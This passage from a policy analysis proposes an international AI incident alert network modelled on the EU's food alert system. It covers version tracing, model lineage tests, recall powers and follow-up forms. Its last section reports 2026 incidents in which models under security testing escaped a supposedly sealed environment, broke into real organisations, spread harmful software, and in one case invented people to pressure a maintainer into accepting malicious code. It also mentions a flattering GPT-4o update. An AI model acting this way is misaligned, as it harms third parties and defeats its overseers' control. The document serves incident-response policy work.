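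Model names can also be imprecise. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, found that the new version flattered users excessively, and withdrew it within days. Users saw the same model name throughout. A food producer that put one lot number on three different recipes would make its records almost useless, so an AI network should require a new identifier for every change to a model, however small.

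The legal presumption about batches would work well for model versions. All copies of a version have the same parameters, so they are more alike than jars of soup from the same batch. Regulators could presume that a fault in one copy affects the rest unless a company shows that its own filters or permissions prevent the harm.

### Models served by their provider

A provider that runs a model on its own computers can usually tell which accounts used a particular version and when. It could list the affected business customers by country within hours, and often has an email address for each. A supermarket seldom knows who bought a tin of formula unless the shopper used a loyalty card.

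A regulator with power over the provider could demand that list and the dates each version was in use. The AI Office could do this under its existing power to demand documents, but a regulator in Chile would normally have to ask the provider's home state. Regulators could trace the hazard this way only as far as the account. If the account belongs to a software company with 40 hospitals as customers, the provider may not know the hospitals' names.

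Finding out who was harmed requires more information than finding out who used the model. To identify every hospital that lost files, the provider would have to search the commands its model had issued, which it may have deleted. In 2025, OpenAI normally deleted business customers' API logs after 30 days, and some customers could arrange for it to store no content at all. If an AI fault went unnoticed for over a year, as the contaminated formula oil did, a 30-day log would cover only the last month.

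Companies have good reasons to delete logs. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, and a company that keeps those conversations can lose them to thieves. EU data protection law lets companies keep personal data only as long as they need it for a stated purpose. A new law could make safety investigations one of those purposes, but it could not require companies to keep everything. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that required telephone and internet companies to retain data about nearly everyone's communications, even though the directive did not cover what people said.

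An order to stop deleting data is easier to justify because it follows a particular event. From May to September 2025, a US court required OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, as evidence in a copyright case involving The New York Times. An AI alert could similarly require a provider to preserve its logs for the affected version. This would not recover data the provider had already deleted or never stored.

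The sensible minimum is a record of which account used which version on which dates, kept for several years without the conversations. This would be enough to trace business customers and would reveal fairly little about anyone's private life. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, but this requirement depends on the high-risk rules that the EU has postponed.

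### Models resold through cloud platforms and applications

Many companies buy access to a model through an intermediary. Suppose a Dublin company sells 40 hospitals a triage tool that uses a US provider's model through a cloud platform. The platform knows the Dublin company is a customer, but only the Dublin company knows which hospitals use the tool. The provider may not know about the company or the hospitals. Amazon, for example, says the providers of models on its Bedrock service can't see customers' prompts.

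An authority would have to ask the platform who its customers are and then ask each customer the same question, much as officials did with the paprika. Article 18 gives food officials a right to these answers from every business in the chain, but the EU AI Act has no general rule that every company must name its model suppliers and business customers on demand. It does require providers of general-purpose models to give technical documentation to companies that build on them, with some exceptions for open-source models.

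Customers may not know which model they are using. In March 2026, the US company Cursor released Composer 2, a coding model. After users noticed references to Kimi, a model family from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, Cursor confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). A Cursor executive said that the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the computing that went into the final model.

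Willison (2026) reproduces Moonshot's reply, which said that Cursor used Kimi through a third company, Fireworks AI, under an authorised commercial partnership. So the companies already knew about the chain from Moonshot to Fireworks to Cursor. A regulator with a right like the one in Article 18 could have learned of it with a single request to Cursor. Without such a right, a software team that had only heard of Composer would not have known that a warning about Kimi K2.5 applied to them.

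Knowing the supplier would still leave questions open. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5, the next version, has the same base, but that Cursor has not disclosed the additional data it used to train the model. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) notes that Cursor also relies on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. An application that offers several models needs to record which one handled each request, or its customers will be in the same position as the Polish soup factory.

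### Open-weight models that people copy and modify

Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, the provider has no further record of it. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public collection, and reconstructed family trees from what developers had declared. One IBM model had 146 known descendants, 18 of which came directly from it. Five of these were fine-tunes and 13 were quantized versions, which are compressed to run on cheaper computers.

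These trees are incomplete because developers don't have to name a model's parent, and Hugging Face doesn't check the names they give. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites earlier research which found that more than 60% of models on the site declare no parent. Some of these models were trained from scratch and have no parent to declare, but training from scratch is expensive, so it seems unlikely to explain most of the missing declarations.

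An authority could ask Hugging Face who had uploaded modified versions of a model and, if the model requires registration, who had requested access. It could also ask cloud companies which models they host. Their records would not show what happened to a copy after someone put it on a private server or passed it to a colleague on a disk.

Officials can easily recognise an exact copy of a model if they can examine the file. They can calculate its checksum, a short code that depends on every number in the file, and compare it with the original's. But changing a single parameter changes the checksum, so this method cannot identify a modified model.

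Modified models matter because they can inherit faults. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) cites evidence that adversarial prompts developed against a model work better on its fine-tuned descendants than prompts developed against unrelated models. If the Lyon jailbreak worked on an open-weight model, that model's descendants would be the obvious ones to test next. Officials could often stop tracing at the quantized versions, even though each could have thousands of users, because 99.41% of those on Hugging Face have no descendants, according to *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025).

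### Identifying a model's ancestry

Researchers have developed tests that do for models roughly what PulseNet does for bacteria. Some compare the models' weights, while others compare their answers.

Fine-tuning usually changes a model's parameters only slightly. Bin Adil and Aamir built a tool that measures how similar two models' parameters are at the same positions. For a model of about 15 gigabytes, it samples 100 to 300 megabytes and takes about two minutes on a laptop. A quantized copy of one Mistral model scored 0.998 for similarity with its parent and 0.003 with an unrelated model of the same shape.

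In tests on real models whose developers had documented the parent, the tool identified the right parent in all 13 scored cases and made no false matches in 107 comparisons. However, a perfect score on 13 cases is statistically compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 20%. The score also excludes two difficult models on which the tool was expected to abstain. The tool found no match for one of them, SOLAR-10.7B, whose developers had expanded its parent from 32 layers to 48. For the other, a heavily compressed copy, it ranked the true parent first but gave no verdict.

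The tool can also analyse merges, which combine the parameters of several models. For one merge with published proportions of 36%, 34% and 30%, it estimated 37%, 35% and 29%. Investigators could use such estimates to decide which parent model's faults to look for first, but they must already have a list of possible parents.

Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, likewise separated descendants from independent models without error on their main benchmarks, which used fairly small models. They also correctly classified ten public models as related to LLaMA-2 or not. Their method treats distilled models as unrelated. Distillation trains a new model to imitate an older one's answers, so the two share no parameters even if they share flaws, and no comparison of weights can detect the connection.

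Other changes can hide a relationship too. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports that long further training and the removal of parts of a network weaken many fingerprints based on weights. Someone who had stolen a model could make such changes deliberately. A match also may not show which model came first, although *Witness Overlap* (2026) presents a method for working that out. Investigators need to know this because a fault in a child model may not exist in its parent.

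Tests that compare models' answers are useful when a company lets people use a model but not inspect it. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) gave pairs of models the same random prompts and checked how often they produced the same next word. Across more than 600 models, 90% to 95% of the relationships the test reported were real, and the test found 80% to 90% of all real relationships.

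The method performed much worse when Zhang and colleagues tested it on pairs in which the two models often received prompts in different formats, as can happen when a company turns a base model into a chatbot. With a threshold that wrongly matched 1% of unrelated pairs, it found only 19% of related ones.

Their own method, Stemma, found 88% of related pairs at the same threshold. It uses 40 multiple-choice questions on which a model reliably gives an unusual wrong answer, because the model's descendants tend to make the same mistakes. In one example, a descendant matched its parent's answers on 39 of the 40 questions, while an unrelated model matched them on only ten. In a separate test that varied system prompts and other settings, Stemma found 94% of related pairs. However, the models were much smaller than frontier models, and nobody had altered them to evade the test.

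A model's answers identify its family more reliably than its parent. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) looked for the parents of five distilled DeepSeek models, which DeepSeek had made by further training other companies' models. The true parent was among the top two candidates every time but came first only once. Models that shared training data but no parameters scored 0.48 for similarity, higher than the 0.39 for fine-tunes and their parents, although the gap nearly disappeared after a correction for shared vocabulary. Sensitivity to shared training data makes descent harder to prove, but it could help a regulator find models trained on the same contaminated dataset.

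Even an ancestry test with a small error rate can produce mostly false matches when a regulator runs it on millions of models. Suppose a regulator used a test as accurate as Stemma to look for 1,000 descendants of a flawed model among the 2.9 million models on Hugging Face. The test would identify about 880 of them and wrongly flag about 29,000 other models, so only 3% of the matches would be right. The regulator should begin with models whose declared parent, size or name makes a connection plausible, and then use the test to narrow that list.

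A match between models can also start a dispute between companies or governments. Bin Adil and Aamir describe a case from July 2025, when an anonymous group reported that Huawei's Pangu Pro model closely resembled Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. On one measure the similarity was 0.927, compared with about 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated models. Huawei denied deriving its model from Alibaba's, the group's analysis disappeared from the internet, and no neutral party could repeat it. Zhang and colleagues warn against basing enforcement on their test alone.

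Once an ancestry test has produced a list of likely relatives, a safety regulator can try the Lyon jailbreak on each one, which is often simpler than proving descent. A model that gives dangerous instructions needs attention whichever model it came from. But both kinds of test require access to the model's parameters or its answers, so neither can find a copy that someone runs in secret.

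## Removing the hazard and reporting back

RASFF has no inspectors and does not recall products itself. Once regulators know where a hazard has gone, a company or an authority in each country still has to take it off the market for the alert to protect people. Other members learn the result only if someone reports it.

### Who removes unsafe food

The European Union's general food law places the main duty on the company. Article 19 of Regulation 178/2002 requires a food business to start withdrawing a product that has left its control as soon as it has reason to believe the product is unsafe, and to inform the authorities. If the food may have reached consumers, the company must tell them why it is withdrawing it, and must recall what they have already bought if nothing less would protect them. A shop that only sells the product must remove it from its own shelves and pass on any information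 that helps others trace it.

Article 19 also forbids a company to discourage anyone from cooperating with the authorities to reduce a risk. An AI version of this rule could stop a provider from using a confidentiality agreement to silence an engineer who knows a fix does not work.

National authorities check that companies do all this, and penalise those that don't. If they have reason to suspect a food is unsafe, they can order its withdrawal even when it meets every specific rule. They can also take temporary measures while the science is uncertain, as long as the measures are proportionate and officials review them within a reasonable time.

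In October 2025, Slovenian authorities found the painkiller paracetamol in a shipment of gherkins from India. According to the European Commission's annual report, the gherkins came off the market immediately, although nobody had fully defined the risk. The possible explanations included recycled acetic acid from a paracetamol factory and polluted irrigation water. AI regulators would need the same freedom to act before anyone can explain a fault, because engineers often can't say why a model behaved as it did.

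Border posts stop further shipments. Under the European Commission's 2016 handbook, a serious risk, or repeated findings about the same company or hazard, could trigger reinforced checks on later shipments of animal products. For plant products, the Commission keeps lists of foods and countries of origin that need extra checks, and must review them at least every six months. These checks find many hazards before the food goes on sale. In 2025, border controls triggered 77% of the notifications about mould toxins in fruit and vegetables, and officials turned the goods away in three-quarters of those cases.

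Under Article 53 of the law that covers the rapid alert system, the Commission must act if national measures can't contain a serious risk. It must suspend sales or imports, set special conditions or take another interim measure. A committee of member states normally votes first. In an emergency the Commission can act after consulting the countries concerned, but the measure must go through the committee procedure within ten working days. The import rules for Chinese oil in the formula case were an Article 53 measure.

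A country that has asked for emergency measures can adopt its own if the Commission does not act. It must tell the other members immediately, and it can keep its measures until there is a common decision. This would be a useful rule for an AI network, because a country that believes its hospitals are in danger could act without waiting for a hub or home state to agree.

### Reporting what happened

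Under the European Commission's 2019 regulation, a member that acts on a warning must immediately send a follow-up describing what it did. It must also immediately report any new facts about the case. Follow-ups go to the whole network, so a Danish official can read the result of an Irish test without asking for it. When one member sends a cargo back to another, the first must describe the goods it returned and the second must explain what it did with them, which makes it harder for the goods to go quietly back on sale.

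Members can also ask each other questions. The European Commission's 2022 instructions for iRASFF set a standard deadline of ten days, which the official asking can shorten. A reply automatically closes the request, but the official can reopen it with a new deadline if the reply is inadequate. The 2016 handbook advised contact points that did not yet have an answer to send a holding reply explaining why and saying when the answer might come. The Commission emailed reminders about its own questions after four weeks.

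The rule for closing a file is the weakest. iRASFF automatically closes a notification once members have answered all the requests, or if the last request goes unanswered for six months. If the Commission had sent its questions about the formula oil to an uncooperative RASFF member instead of to China through INFOSAN, the file could have closed after six months without an answer. The older handbook had a better procedure for alerts, in which the Commission closed an alert only after deciding that it expected nothing more from any country.

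### How fully members comply

The most useful figure would be the share of affected members that report what they did after each alert, but neither the Commission's annual report nor the audits and studies of RASFF seem to include it. The available evidence is indirect, and some of it is old.

The formula case produced 464 follow-ups to 13 notifications, or about 36 each. Members clearly use the system in a crisis that involves babies and makes the news, but the case does not show how they handle routine problems, such as a batch of mouldy figs.

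Safety Gate publishes a broader count. National authorities reported 4,671 alerts and 5,794 follow-up actions in 2025 (European Commission, *Commission's 2025 Safety Gate Report shows increased action against dangerous products*, 2026). That is about 1.2 actions per alert in a network of around 30 countries. The figure is not a compliance rate, because most authorities may not have found the product. To make this distinction clear, the hub should count "we looked and found nothing" separately from no reply.

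In *The Commission's management of the system of veterinary checks for meat imports* (2011), the European Court of Auditors found that officials were widely satisfied with RASFF but responded to one another's alerts with different intensity. France, for example, started reinforced checks only if the country that issued the alert shared its criteria for analysis. The auditors visited authorities in France, the Netherlands, Spain and Romania, and joined Commission inspections in three other countries.

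In one case, an exporting country reported a problem with meat it had sent to the EU. Member states heard about it a week later, too late to send all the meat back before it reached the market. The European Court of Auditors blamed the lack of clearly understood rules for launching alerts and acting on them. The EU has since rewritten those rules twice, so the audit is better evidence of how alerts can fail than of how often they fail now.

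Some delays occur before a follow-up is possible. *Serious Notifications on Food Contact Materials in the EU RASFF* measured the time between sampling and notification for serious border rejections of products such as kitchenware. Only 46% went out within 30 days of sampling, and 29% took more than 50 days. Laboratory testing accounted for part of the delay. The rejected goods never reached shops, but until the notification went out, inspectors at other ports had no reason to look for the same product.

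Concern about delays has returned since the formula recalls. In April 2026 the EU's ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry with a letter to the Commission titled *How the European Commission ensures the protection of consumers from food-related hazards*. She asked how often members and the Commission had missed the 48-hour and 24-hour deadlines over the previous two years, and requested a reply by 20 July. Her question suggests that the Commission does not routinely publish these figures. She did not ask how many members reported their actions after an alert.

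The Commission can open an infringement procedure against a member state that notifies late, as EUbusiness explains. Such procedures can take years, so they may deter a government that repeatedly breaks the rules but can't speed up a reply that other countries need urgently. An AI hub could not use even this remedy against the United States or China. Since embarrassment may be the only penalty available, the hub should publish each member's reply rate from the first year.

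### How a provider removes a fault

A provider that runs a model on its own computers can remove a fault much faster than a food company can empty shops. OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o overly flattering on Friday 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI, staff changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday to reduce the problem, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. None of ChatGPT's around 500 million weekly users had to return or install anything.

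Other measures are available when there is no good earlier version or the fault lies elsewhere.

| Measure | Example | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Restore an earlier version | OpenAI, GPT-4o, April 2025 | Bad advice that users have already received |
| Patch the surrounding software or instructions | xAI, July 2025, after Grok posted antisemitic messages | The same model, which may misbehave under other instructions |
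| Add a filter | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4, May 2025, to block help with weapons of mass destruction | The model's underlying knowledge |
| Suspend one function | Google, Gemini's images of people, February to August 2024 | All other functions |
| Close accounts | Anthropic, September 2025, during a state-linked hacking campaign | The users, who can open new accounts or use another model |
| Halt training or testing | OpenAI, by its own account, for its most capable models, 20 September to 1 October 2026 | Anything the model did before the halt |

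Anthropic's filter resembles a temporary measure under food law. The company had not established that Claude Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need the stronger protection, but it could not rule this out, so it released the model with the filter.

Closing accounts took longer. Anthropic detected the hacking campaign in mid-September 2025 and took about ten days to work out its extent, closing accounts as it identified them. The attackers could keep using any account the company had not yet found.

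Halting a model matters most before release, when outside regulators may not know that it exists. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that OpenAI paused its most capable models in autumn 2026 after a research model gained limited internet access. It also describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The 35 seconds start when someone gives the order, just as RASFF's 48 hours start when the contact point hears of the risk. If monitors took six hours to notice a problem, a fast halt would make little difference. Stopping the model also would not retrieve a file it had already sent to another computer.

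Removing a model can itself do harm. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users complained that it restored the old model for paying customers within days. Withdrawing a model could disrupt patient care at a hospital whose triage software depended on it. Food recalls carry a similar risk. In 2022, a recall and factory closure at Abbott contributed to a severe shortage of infant formula in the United States. Regulators issuing an AI alert should therefore request the least disruptive measure that removes the danger. In the case of the deleted records, revoking the model's permission to delete files would protect hospitals while letting them keep using the model.

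### Legal powers over models

The EU has the most explicit powers. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can request that the provider of a general-purpose model reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. The AI Office can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding. A provider that ignores a request risks a fine.

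This is weaker than the Commission's power over food in an emergency. The Act has no equivalent of the ten-working-day procedure, and its main sanction for refusing is a fine, which a large company might contest. The Act defines the recall of an AI system to include disabling its use, which suits software, but it does not separately define the recall of a model. Lawyers could dispute whether a provider must do anything about copies it does not control.

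National authorities have a different power over AI systems, the finished products built on models. Under Article 79, they can require a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the Act, within 15 working days at most. If the company fails to act, the authority can restrict the system in its own country and must notify the other national authorities. Unless another member state or the Commission objects within three months, every member state must take appropriate measures too. The objection period is 30 days for uses that the Act bans. This process comes close to a coordinated recall, but three months is a long time for a fault that could spread to every hospital in a day.

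The Commission does not appear to have used Article 93 against any model. It gained the power to enforce these rules only in August 2026, so this is weak evidence about whether it would. Article 79 has been of limited use because the EU postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems.

Authorities have, however, used older laws to restrict AI services. On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it four weeks later, after making changes the authority had requested. In January 2025, the same authority issued a similar order against DeepSeek's chatbot. People in Italy could still download the parameters of DeepSeek's R1 model, because the order covered the company's handling of personal data and not copies of the model.

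US regulators have gone further with much smaller models. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete facial recognition models it had built from customers' pictures without proper consent. The commission acted because the company had deceived its customers, not because the models had behaved dangerously. California's law on frontier models allows fines of up to $1 million for a violation, but it doesn't allow the state to take a dangerous model off the market.

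China's rules on generative AI allow authorities to suspend a service whose provider refuses to correct a violation, and to have technical measures taken against foreign services that break the rules. The rules cover services offered to the public in China, so they would not necessarily stop a Chinese provider from offering the same model abroad.

Under EU food law, a company can't export harmful food to a country outside the EU, even if that country would accept it. The AI Act has no comparable rule, so a provider could withdraw a faulty model in Portugal and keep selling it in Chile. In an AI alert network, the home state should have to report whether a correction applies worldwide and, if not, which countries still have the faulty version.

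### Why nobody can recall released weights

The provider of an open-weight model can't build in a reliable off switch, because users can remove it or run the model with different software.

Even quick withdrawals have failed. In April 2024, researchers at Microsoft released a model, WizardLM-2, and took it down within about a day because they had forgotten to test it for toxic output. Other people had already downloaded it and posted copies. In August 2024, Runway removed the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 from its page on Hugging Face, but a copy soon appeared on another page of the same site. Both companies wanted the models off their pages, so a legal power to order the removal would have added little.

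Delisting can still help because many people will look for a model only on Hugging Face. The largest models also need hardware that few people own. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters, so most of its users rely on a company to run it. If the main cloud companies stopped offering a faulty model, most ordinary users would lose access, but a government or a well-funded criminal group would not.

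Warnings work best when the users themselves would be harmed. A hospital that runs its own copy of a model has a strong reason to install a corrected version if it learns that the old one deletes records. The provider can help by publishing the correction and a simple way to check which version is running. Regulators can't see most of these copies, for the same reasons that tracing is difficult, so the warning has to be public.

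When users want to exploit the fault, the remaining option is to defend their targets. If an open-weight model helps criminals break into a widely used hospital program, the program's maker can fix the flaw and hospitals can install the fix. If a model gives good instructions for growing a pathogen, companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders more strictly. These measures protect against every copy of the model, including secret ones. But they shift the work of protection from the provider to the people at risk, and some targets, such as a city's population, are much harder to protect than a computer program.

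### The comparison with eaten food

Food recalls are also imperfect, as a defender of open-weight models might object. Nobody can recall formula that a baby has already drunk, and some families never hear about the recall. But this objection overlooks how the remaining danger changes over time.

Suppose a factory has sold 10,000 contaminated tins of baby food, and families have used 6,000 of them by the day of the recall. If the recall recovers 80% of the rest, 800 tins remain. These tins cannot multiply, and each is dangerous only until it is empty, so the danger shrinks even if the authorities do nothing more.

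Suppose 10,000 people have downloaded a faulty model and 99% of them delete it after a warning. The 100 remaining copies can run for years, serve any number of users and be copied again. Models have a kind of shelf life because they become outdated, but instructions for making a nerve agent still work after better models are released.

Whether this matters depends on who keeps the copies. If the fault deletes hospital records, the 9,900 people who respond to the warning probably include nearly every hospital, so deleting their copies prevents most of the harm. For accidental faults like this one, the reply is largely right, and warning users of an open-weight model can work about as well as a food recall. But if the fault is that the model helps people attack others, those who keep it are likely to include the people who want that help, whereas few people who buy contaminated formula want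 the toxin. Deleting 99% of the copies might then prevent very little harm.

Regulators should record for each open-weight alert whether the fault mainly endangers the user or other people. A warning and a corrected version may be enough when the danger is mainly to the user, but a fault that mainly endangers other people calls for defensive measures from the first day.

### A follow-up duty for AI

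Food and product regulators have forms that an AI network could adapt. An older RASFF template, *Follow-up / Additional Information Notification*, has fields for the reacting country, the date of reaction, the product and a contact person, with separate sections for hazards, measures and traceability. The form for other consumer products, in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/417*, also has fields to mark whether the follow-up is confidential and to give the justification.

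Dates need more care on an AI incident form. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the Commission's AI incident template includes an "end date" without defining it. It could mean the day the provider fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. These can be weeks apart if a hospital keeps making decisions with records that a model corrupted before the fix. Sidhu and colleagues also describe a proposal to mark each date as known, estimated or unknown.

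A draft form could look like this:

| Field | What the member enters |
|---|---|
| Alert and reacting country | Reference number, authority and a named contact |
| Presence | Whether anyone in the country uses the affected version: yes, no or unknown |
| Action | What the authority did and what the provider or users did, with dates |
| Coverage | Countries, versions and resellers to which the correction applies |
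| Evidence | Who tested the correction, how, and in how many attempts |
| Dates | When the correction took effect and when the harm stopped, each marked known, estimated or unknown |
| Remaining hazard | Copies, older versions or customers that the correction did not reach |
| Confidentiality | Fields to restrict, with a reason for each |
| Next update | A date, or "none expected" with a reason |

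The number of attempts matters because a fault may appear only occasionally. In the sample alert about the Lyon jailbreak, the wording worked in 3% of attempts on one model. If the provider's correction did nothing, a regulator who tried the jailbreak 20 times would still have about a 54% chance of never seeing it work. With 100 attempts, the chance falls to about 5%. If a member reported only "tested, no problem found", the others could not judge how much the test showed.

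Each country's deadlines should reflect its ability to act. After an alert, the provider's home state would have 24 hours to confirm that it had contacted the provider, and 48 hours to report what the provider had done or planned to do. Every other affected country would have ten working days to say whether anyone there used the model and what the country had done in response. A member that could not answer in time would have to explain why and give a new date. Any member that took a measure or learned an important new fact would report it immediately, and the home state would send an update at least every four weeks while the file was open. The EU code already requires providers to update their incident reports at that interval, so the home state could reuse much of that material.

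The hub would close a file as "resolved" only if three conditions held:

- someone other than the provider had tested the correction
- every affected country had answered
- nobody had reported the same fault for 30 days after the correction

The hub would never treat silence as an answer. If a country missed its deadline, the hub would show this to every member and ask the country again. After six months, it could archive the file as "closed without a reply from [country]". Officials could then search for these cases, which they could not do if the platform marked every archived file only as "closed".

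An alert about an open-weight model might never meet the conditions for "resolved", because nobody could show that the hazard was gone. The hub should convert it into a standing warning that names the model and lists the available defences. Members would review the warning every six months, since EU rules require the lists of foods subject to extra checks to be reviewed at least that often. They could end the warning once the defences worked or the model no longer gave attackers any meaningful advantage.

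## Applying the food rules to the model incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, four AI developers and a British government institute disclosed that models undergoing security tests had attacked real people or organisations. These cases test the food rules more realistically than invented ones would, because some of the dates are public. Most also turned out to share a supplier, as the infant formula recalls did.

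### One test environment and four developers

Anthropic discovered the cases because of a separate accident. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that models it was testing internally had escaped from a sealed environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the records of its own security tests for similar incidents. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and had found three incidents by 24 July, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

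All three involved a test environment run by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities for AI developers. In each test, Anthropic's model, Claude, was instructed to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information, and was told that it was in a simulation without internet access. But a setup mistake had left the connection open, and Claude entered the systems of three real organisations. In the most serious case, it reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, it published harmful software in a public collection of code, and 15 outside systems ran it in the hour or so before the collection's own security removed it.

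Other developers had used Irregular too. On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI that an OpenAI model had broken into a real website during a similar test, as OpenAI (2026) disclosed in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*. Meta said on 5 August that one of its models had exploited a weakness in an outside service, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Google said nothing publicly until September, when journalists reported that its Gemini models had entered three companies' systems in May.

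Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that Irregular then confirmed that all four companies' breaches were part of the same issue. The public had received four announcements over seven weeks about a single fault at one supplier. The formula notifications also looked at first like unrelated problems at different factories, but food authorities could connect them in a shared file.

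Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each describe a fictional target that happened to have the same name as a real business. The public accounts don't show whether it was the same business each time. If it was, models from three developers broke into one company, and only Irregular or a regulator with all three reports could have noticed. With a shared file, regulators might have been able to settle at least this question.

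### The British institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the government's science and technology department (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*). In July it ran a security exercise 122 times with seven models. It gave them internet access and switched off their developers' misuse filters to measure the most the models could do.

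AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes ten runs in which models took 19 actions against real people or organisations outside the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

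### When each party found out

In the table, "not stated" means only that the companies' statements and the press reports give no date, not that nobody was told.

| Incident | Happened | Developer or tester noticed | Government told | Affected party told | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first three incidents | From April | 24 July | Not stated | 27 July; one organisation not reached until later | 30 July |
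| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | Not stated | Told, but date not stated | September |
| OpenAI, at Irregular | Not stated | 29 July | Not stated | Told, but date not stated | 4 August |
| Meta | Not stated | Late July | Not stated | Not stated | 5 August |
| Google | May | Late July | Not stated | Told, but date not stated | 18 September |
| AISI's test | 25 to 28 July | 28 July | 28 July, since AISI is a government body | GitHub, the site that hosted the project, before 4 August | 4 August |

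Constantin dates all the Irregular incidents to May. Anthropic, which has the records of its own tests, dates its earliest incidents to January and April, so the May date is reliable only for Google.

RASFF's deadlines begin when an authority receives a report, so that date matters most to an alert network, but the table gives it only for AISI's case. The developers may have told governments in confidence. If the breaches counted as serious under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, for example, Anthropic would have had five days from 24 July to inform the AI Office. The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* reports that Irregular, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic did not answer when asked whether the police had contacted them.

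The longest delays came before anyone noticed the incidents. Anthropic found its April incidents after roughly three months and the January one after at least six. The first two organisations it managed to contact had not detected the intrusions themselves. AISI noticed its incident after only three days because its ordinary security monitoring picked up unusual data leaving its systems, and it then stopped the tests within about an hour.

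### The RASFF clock

If every developer had told its national regulator about an incident on the day it learned of it, RASFF's limits of 48 hours for the contact point and 24 hours for the hub would give these dates.

| Incident | Report to regulator | All members warned by | Published | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first three | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July | 3 days |
| AISI's test | 28 July | 31 July | 4 August | 4 days |
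| OpenAI, at Irregular | 29 July | 1 August | 4 August | 3 days |
| Meta | 31 July at the latest | 3 August | 5 August | At least 2 days |
| Google | 31 July at the latest | 3 August | 18 September | At least 46 days |
| Anthropic, fourth | Unknown day in August | 4 August to 3 September | September | Impossible to calculate |

The gain is small except for Google, and the first row optimistically assumes that Anthropic would have reported on 27 July, when it told Irregular and the affected organisations. Other countries would then have received the alert on 30 July, the day Anthropic published the incident on its website. If Anthropic had used the five days that the EU code allows, the alert would have arrived two days after publication.

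This result partly reflects well on the companies. Nestlé took about ten days to tell an authority about the toxin in its formula, while Anthropic took six to disclose its incident publicly. A fixed deadline adds little when a company wants to publish quickly, but much more when it sees no reason to publish, as Google did.

AISI's case is different because a government detected the activity and the models were foreign. AISI told OpenAI on 3 August, six days after detecting it. Under RASFF's rules, the US contact point would have known by 31 July and could have called both developers that day.

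### Whether others could have checked in time

Anthropic found its three incidents about a day after it began looking, so a developer that received an alert on Monday 27 July might have had the first results of its own check on Tuesday.

Anthropic's quick search missed some test records, and in August the company found the January incident among them. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious, according to its September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. A developer that reports finding nothing in a follow-up should therefore state what it searched and how.

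The alert would have come about two months too late to prevent anything at Google, whose models had entered the three companies' systems in May. The public dates don't show whether it would have come in time for OpenAI or Meta, because neither company has said when it last ran a test in the faulty environment, and Irregular has not said when it closed the connection. If OpenAI was still running tests there on 27 July, an alert that day could have stopped them two days before Irregular's call.

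AISI's test began on 25 July, the day after Anthropic made its discovery. An alert sent at the 72-hour limit would have reached AISI on the 27th, when the test was already under way, and saved about a day. A phone call on the 24th would have come before the first run.

AISI probably would not have cancelled the test, though. OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face had been public for four days when AISI went ahead with internet access switched on. AISI accepts in its report that it did not revisit its judgement about that risk quickly enough as models improved. But OpenAI had described models escaping from a sealed environment, and a team that deliberately gave its models internet access could reasonably think this irrelevant. A warning that models in security exercises were attacking any real system they could reach would have been harder to dismiss.

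Noticing the incidents sooner would have helped far more than any deadline. If Anthropic had found the January incident that month and reported it the same day, every member would have known by 3 February. That was at least eight weeks before Anthropic's April incidents and longer before Google's in May, so Irregular could have closed the connection before they happened.

### The alert as a contact point might write it

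Suppose an AI network had existed, the United States had belonged to it, and Anthropic had notified the US contact point on Friday 24 July. The duty officer could have sent the following alert on Sunday. The form and reference number are invented, but the facts are those Anthropic published four days later.

| Field | Entry | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Reference and category | AI-2026-031, alert notification | Poor |
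| Product | Security test environment run by Irregular, used with Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model, all without their usual protection against misuse | Poor |
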